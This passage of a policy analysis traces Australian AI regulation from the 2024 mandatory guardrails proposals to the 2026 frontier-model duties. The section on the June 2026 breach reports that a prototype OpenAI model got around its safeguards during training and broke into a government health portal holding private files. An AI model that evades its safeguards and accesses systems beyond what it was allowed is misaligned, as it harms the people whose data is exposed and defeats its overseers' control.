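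The tenth guardrail could have been demanding or quite mild, depending on who carried out the assessments. The Department suggested developers, third parties or government bodies, but did not choose between them. A developer certifying its own product would face much less pressure than one that needed an outsider's approval, although regulators could still inspect its records.

Alongside the proposals, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released the first Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which also had ten guardrails. The *TCA Summary*, a briefing by the Tech Council of Australia, a technology industry group, for its members, sets out both lists, and the first nine items are almost identical. The voluntary standard's tenth item is to engage with stakeholders and consider their needs, instead of the conformity assessment in the mandatory list. The first edition was aimed at deployers,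 so it left much of the guidance for developers for later.

A deployer that followed the standard would therefore have done much of the work needed to comply with the mandatory scheme, though it would still have to prove its compliance. This was partly why the Department recommended the standard. In February DIGI had treated the forthcoming standard as a reason to hold off on an AI-specific expectation, but the government was using it to prepare businesses for binding rules.

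### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The Department offered three legal routes and did not name a favourite.

Under the first option, the government would add the guardrails to existing laws one at a time. For a bank's credit model, that would mean amending financial law and leaving enforcement to the bank's existing regulator. This would limit duplication for companies in a single sector and let the government learn as it went. But it could be slow, and regulators might adopt different definitions or have other priorities. Existing laws would also limit what regulators could do. Medicines law allows checks before a product reaches the market, but many other laws do not.

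The second route was a framework law containing one set of definitions and guardrails. These would have no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them, so the bank would have no new obligations until the financial law changed. The framework would make the rules more consistent, but it would still be difficult to regulate a company that only developed models, because few existing laws covered it.

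The third option was an AI Act that imposed duties directly, with an independent regulator, either new or an existing body with expanded powers. The bank and the model's developer would both have duties from the start. The Department assessed this option most favourably. It thought the Act would give the most consistent coverage and enforcement, but acknowledged that it could add complexity and duplicate other laws.

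An AI Act was presumably the option furthest from DIGI's reported position, but the proposal for one addressed DIGI's usual complaint about overlap. The government would consider letting an existing law take precedence where it met or exceeded the Act's standards. Canada's draft AI law, for instance, excluded medical devices because other legislation covered them. Such an exemption would depend on regulators agreeing about which laws were good enough, which could take some time.

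Industry codes had a minor part in the 2024 proposals. The Department used the online safety codes and standards as a case study of existing law applied to generative AI, but noted that the AI measures it described dealt with the most seriously harmful material. Industry would not have drafted the guardrails under any of the three routes. Companies might instead have used technical standards, such as the international standard for AI management systems, to show that they complied.

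In the table below, "not documented" marks points where DIGI's 2023 view of AI regulation is unknown. The 2024 entries for DIGI come from its submissions on online safety, which are only a rough guide to its views on AI.

| Point | DIGI | Interim response, January 2024 | Proposals paper, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is existing law sufficient? | Yes, according to a 2023 press report | Probably not, especially for preventing harm | No; "not fit for purpose" |
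| Risk-based scope | **2023 view not documented.** In 2024, wanted low-risk online services excluded | Yes; high-risk uses not yet defined | Yes, using principles, but with all general-purpose models included |
| Voluntary or binding duties | **2023 view not documented**, beyond a reported warning against rushed laws. In 2024, accepted binding minimum duties in online safety | Voluntary steps first, while considering binding duties for high-risk uses | Binding for high-risk AI, with a voluntary standard in the meantime |
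| A new AI statute | **2023 view on an AI Act not documented.** Reportedly warned against rushing into new laws | Possible; amending existing laws also possible | One of three options |
| Role of industry codes | **2023 view for AI not documented.** In 2024, preferred codes and standards for minimum duties on high-impact online content | Existing online safety codes continue; industry helps develop a voluntary AI standard | Existing codes continue; no industry drafting of the guardrails |

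## What happened to the guardrails after 2024

The Australian Government (2024) took comments on the proposed mandatory guardrails for four weeks, until 4 October 2024. It never put them into law, and by the end of 2025 it had gone back to relying mainly on existing laws. The binding AI rules it announced in 2026 were mostly for data centres and the developers of the most advanced models, and left out most businesses that use high-risk AI.

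### Responses to the proposals

It is unclear whether DIGI responded. Other large companies did, and their view was close to the one DIGI had reportedly taken in 2023. McGuire (2024), in *Australian AI Act*, a report for the Australian Financial Review, wrote that major banks and technology companies wanted the government to avoid broad new laws and focus on preventing harm from specific high-risk uses, which could include facial recognition. Dozens of companies had made submissions, including National Australia Bank, Amazon and the software company Atlassian. None of these three seems to have been a DIGI member, although Amazon's subsidiary Twitch was.

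These companies were not necessarily against binding rules. A company can oppose an AI Act and still accept a law on facial recognition, and the Department had proposed duties only for high-risk AI and general-purpose models. The dispute was largely about how much AI the law would cover. Credit models could have come under the guardrails, and lending is a large part of a bank's business. With a short list of uses, a bank could see which of its models were covered. But somebody harmed by a use that wasn't on the list would have to wait for the government to add it.

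Industry was also divided. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), a technology industry body, welcomed the proposals and urged the government to adopt the guardrails before the next election (AIIA, 2024). It had taken part in the expert group that advised on them, so its support was not fully independent. It also liked that the guardrails followed international models, which can spare companies that sell software in several countries from having to meet different rules in each.

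CHOICE, in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), supported all ten guardrails and asked for more. It agreed with the Department that every general-purpose model should count as high-risk. It preferred to define high-risk AI by principles rather than a list, because principles were more likely to catch uses nobody had thought of. For banned uses, it suggested a list that the government or regulators could change. The list would start with facial recognition, social scoring that denies people services, and systems designed to manipulate people.

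CHOICE's proposed ban on facial recognition would, as written, have covered people unlocking their own phones, so CHOICE would have had to narrow it. The companies had also mentioned facial recognition as something a targeted law might address. Both sides might have given some support to a law on that subject alone, though they would have disagreed about whether to ban the technology or restrict it.

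CHOICE also wanted developers and deployers to consider when a system was too dangerous to keep running. A company that only has to reduce risks can keep doing so indefinitely without asking whether to switch the system off.

Of the three legal routes, CHOICE again wanted an AI Act, with a commissioner who could use civil and criminal penalties to enforce it. It argued that amending laws sector by sector would be slow and would protect consumers in some markets before others, and that new kinds of business might not fit clearly into any sector. A separate digital ombudsman would take complaints, so people would not have to work out whether their problem concerned privacy, consumer law or human rights. The targeted rules that the companies preferred don't really deal with businesses that fall between sectors, which are likely to be common when a technology is new.

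CHOICE supported its case with a survey of 1,058 households from early 2024. About 77% agreed that the government should make businesses assess the risks of AI products before release, and 69% wanted an independent third party to do it. People tend to agree with statements like these, especially when cost isn't mentioned, but the lower figure for outside assessment suggests that respondents distinguished between the two proposals to some extent.

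The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) also favours an AI Act. Alongside the Act, the Academy requested a national strategy and investment in Australian AI, including computing power and training, so it evidently didn't think regulation would prevent a local industry from growing.

### The return to existing law

A Senate committee set up in March 2024 to examine the adoption of AI helped supporters of an AI Act that November, when its final report recommended a dedicated, economy-wide law for high-risk uses. The opposition Coalition commented separately on the committee's 13 recommendations.

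The government had not legislated the guardrails by the 2025 election. In 2024, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had made a submission on the proposals, *Regulating AI in high-risk settings*, about the definition of high-risk AI and the legal options. Its interim report in August 2025 recommended against mandatory guardrails. According to the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, the Commission favoured existing technology-neutral laws because it wanted to avoid discouraging innovation.

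This was very close to the argument attributed to DIGI two years earlier, but it was harder to dismiss as lobbying because it now came from a public body with no products to sell. Still, the Commission's independence doesn't resolve the government's main concern from January 2024, which was whether existing laws could prevent harm from AI or only punish somebody afterwards.

The government gave up its plans for a dedicated AI Act during 2025, according to the Australian Computer Society article *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. In October the National AI Centre published the Guidance for AI Adoption, a voluntary guide with six practices, compared with ten guardrails in the 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard. It came with editable policy templates for businesses, and the government later offered a million free places on a short online course based on it. A template is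 probably more useful than a standard to a small firm that has just bought a chatbot, but it does little about firms that don't want to follow either.

The Australian Government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The Plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention the mandatory guardrails. In it, the government described existing legal frameworks as "robust" and said that established laws would remain "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Regulators would look for harms in their own fields, and the government would introduce targeted laws where it found a need.

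Fifteen months before the Plan, the Department had called the regulatory system "not fit for purpose". The government had some new evidence by the time of the Plan. The Treasury had reviewed consumer law and found that people had the same protections for AI products as for ordinary goods and services, with only minor points to clarify. That is reassuring for a customer with a defective AI-powered vacuum cleaner, but less help to a person who suspects that a model wrongly rejected her loan application and can't prove it.

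The main new institution in the Plan was an AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators. Regulators were also to report gaps in the law to the Institute. The government gave it $29.8 million over four years and said explicitly that it would not be a regulator, so it would have to persuade others to act if it found a dangerous model.

The government did not respond to the Senate committee until 1 April 2026, more than 16 months after the final report (Australian Government, 2026). It grouped the recommendations by theme and did not say which ones it accepted. On the recommendation for an AI law, it repeated the Plan's sentence about established laws being the foundation, which the senators could reasonably take as a rejection.

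The government took the industry's preferred approach of relying on existing law to regulate AI, but it also made decisions about general law that parts of the industry did not want. In the same response, it confirmed that it would legislate a digital duty of care, which would make technology companies responsible for having systems to prevent a range of online harms. DIGI had opposed a broad duty of care in 2024. The government had also ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would have let AI developers train on protected works without permission. Google had asked in 2023 for copyright rules that would allow fair use of such works.

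### DIGI's proposal to narrow its misinformation code

Voluntary guidance can substitute for law only if companies follow it when it is inconvenient. DIGI's misinformation code, in operation since 2021, gives some idea of how that works in practice. The government withdrew its misinformation bill in November 2024, which left the media regulator without the power to enforce the code or replace it. When DIGI reviewed the code in 2025, it proposed dropping misinformation from it.

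That would have left only disinformation, which is narrower than misinformation because it excludes false claims that people share in good faith. The proposal was at least consistent with the limits on the regulator's powers that DIGI had sought in 2023.

There is a decent case for narrowing the code. Platforms are badly placed to decide what is true in a political argument, and a network of fake accounts is easier to identify than an honest mistake. But false claims often do harm whether or not the person sharing them believes them. A parent who shares a false vaccine claim because she believes it may do as much damage as the person who made it up, and may be more persuasive. Under the narrower code, signatories would no longer have had any commitment to act on her post.

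DIGI and the signatories could consider this change without a regulator's approval. They could not have removed file storage from the online safety rules in the same way, because those rules have legal force. The Guidance for AI Adoption is closer to the misinformation code, because a business can stop following it at any time, although only the government can change its text.

### Mandatory standards in 2026

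In July 2026 the government changed direction again. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, Prime Minister Albanese (2026) announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. They would form a single national framework that was "clear, consistent and mandatory", and the government aimed to bring a bill to Parliament early in 2027. Albanese compared AI with social media, where governments had waited too long to act, and asked the audience to imagine that the world had acted on it a decade earlier.

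Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), another law firm briefing, describes this as a significant shift from the Plan of seven months before. The shift was significant, but the new rules mostly covered matters that the guardrails had not. The accompanying press release, the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, concentrates on large data centres. Their operators would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, and use water efficiently. In April the government had still been working on voluntary principles for data centres. The other main subject was copyright. Albanese said that no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control.

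Albanese did not want to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then lose investment. His position was similar to DIGI's. The government had more bargaining power over data centres than over most AI products, though, since a data centre in Australia needs local land and electricity, while a chatbot can run from almost anywhere. A new Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet would coordinate the work. The department's *Office of AI* page also lists "unlock AI training in Australia" among the office's tasks, so the office had to promote the industry as well as design its rules.

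Five days later ministers published a list of priorities that had more in common with the guardrails, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. As Baker McKenzie summarised them, they were:

- a digital duty of care that would make AI companies build in safety from the start;
- a second round of privacy reforms;
- safer use of AI at work;
- a review of consumer law on surveillance pricing, in which shops use personal data to set prices, and on AI agents that buy and sell;
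- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

The government was in effect taking the first of the Department's three routes from 2024, which was to amend laws one at a time, but it had no common set of guardrails to add to those laws.

State and territory leaders then discussed the plan at National Cabinet, where they agreed that governments needed to manage the energy, water and land use of large data centres. On 20 August Parliament appointed a new joint committee on AI, due to report on 30 November. Its tasks included reviewing whether existing laws were adequate, much the same question the Department had asked the public in June 2023.

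### The OpenAI breach and the plan for a regulator

The government's plans for advanced models became much more specific after a security breach. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got around its safeguards during training, broke into an Australian government health statistics portal and reached a section that held private files. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it messaged a general inbox that staff checked once a day. Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister, said the effect on government systems was minor but called the delay "completely unacceptable".

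The government commissioned a rapid review. By 6 October it was also consulting on mandatory standards covering frontier-model safety as well as power and water, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026).

On 10 November Albanese announced binding duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and a new regulator to enforce them. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that they would have to assess risks and publish their safety frameworks too. The regulator would be able to impose significant penalties and would work with the AI Safety Institute.

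Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) adds that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. Two of them were to consider mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by AI, and criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. Agreeing to consider a measure is a fairly small commitment, but the government had already announced that reporting would be mandatory.

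The breach is some evidence against the view that existing rules were enough. Australia already had laws against hacking, but such laws are mainly written for people who intend to break in, and may not work well when a model does so without being told to. The more obvious gap was in reporting, since the government learned of the breach about three months late, and only because OpenAI told it.

The breach also supports Gradient Institute's 2023 warning that frontier models created risks the discussion paper had missed. The Department's 2023 risk tiers sorted AI by use, so they would have barely applied to this unreleased prototype, which had no users. The 2024 guardrails would have come closer to covering it, because they included general-purpose models and required risk management and security. But much of the testing would have happened before release, and by then the model had already broken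 into the portal.

Someone who shares DIGI's general outlook could instead argue that the government waited for evidence of a specific harm and then proposed rules for the few companies able to cause it, without burdening every business that used AI to screen invoices. That approach is reasonable when the first incident is minor, as this one apparently was, but it would look much worse if the incident had been serious.

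On paper, the November plan is stricter than the guardrails in at least one respect. It requires independent evaluation, whereas in 2024 the Department left open whether developers could assess their own high-risk systems. But the plan covers far fewer organisations. Among DIGI's members, Google, Meta and Microsoft would probably come under the rules because they develop advanced models, while eBay and Spotify probably would not.

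The duties were to be part of the Australian AI Standards legislation, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*, so none would apply before 2027. A bank that used AI to assess loans would still have no general duty to test its model for fairness or to let applicants challenge the result. A separate privacy reform passed in 2024 would require the bank, from 10 December 2026, to state in its privacy policy what kinds of significant decisions it made largely by computer and what personal information it used to make them.
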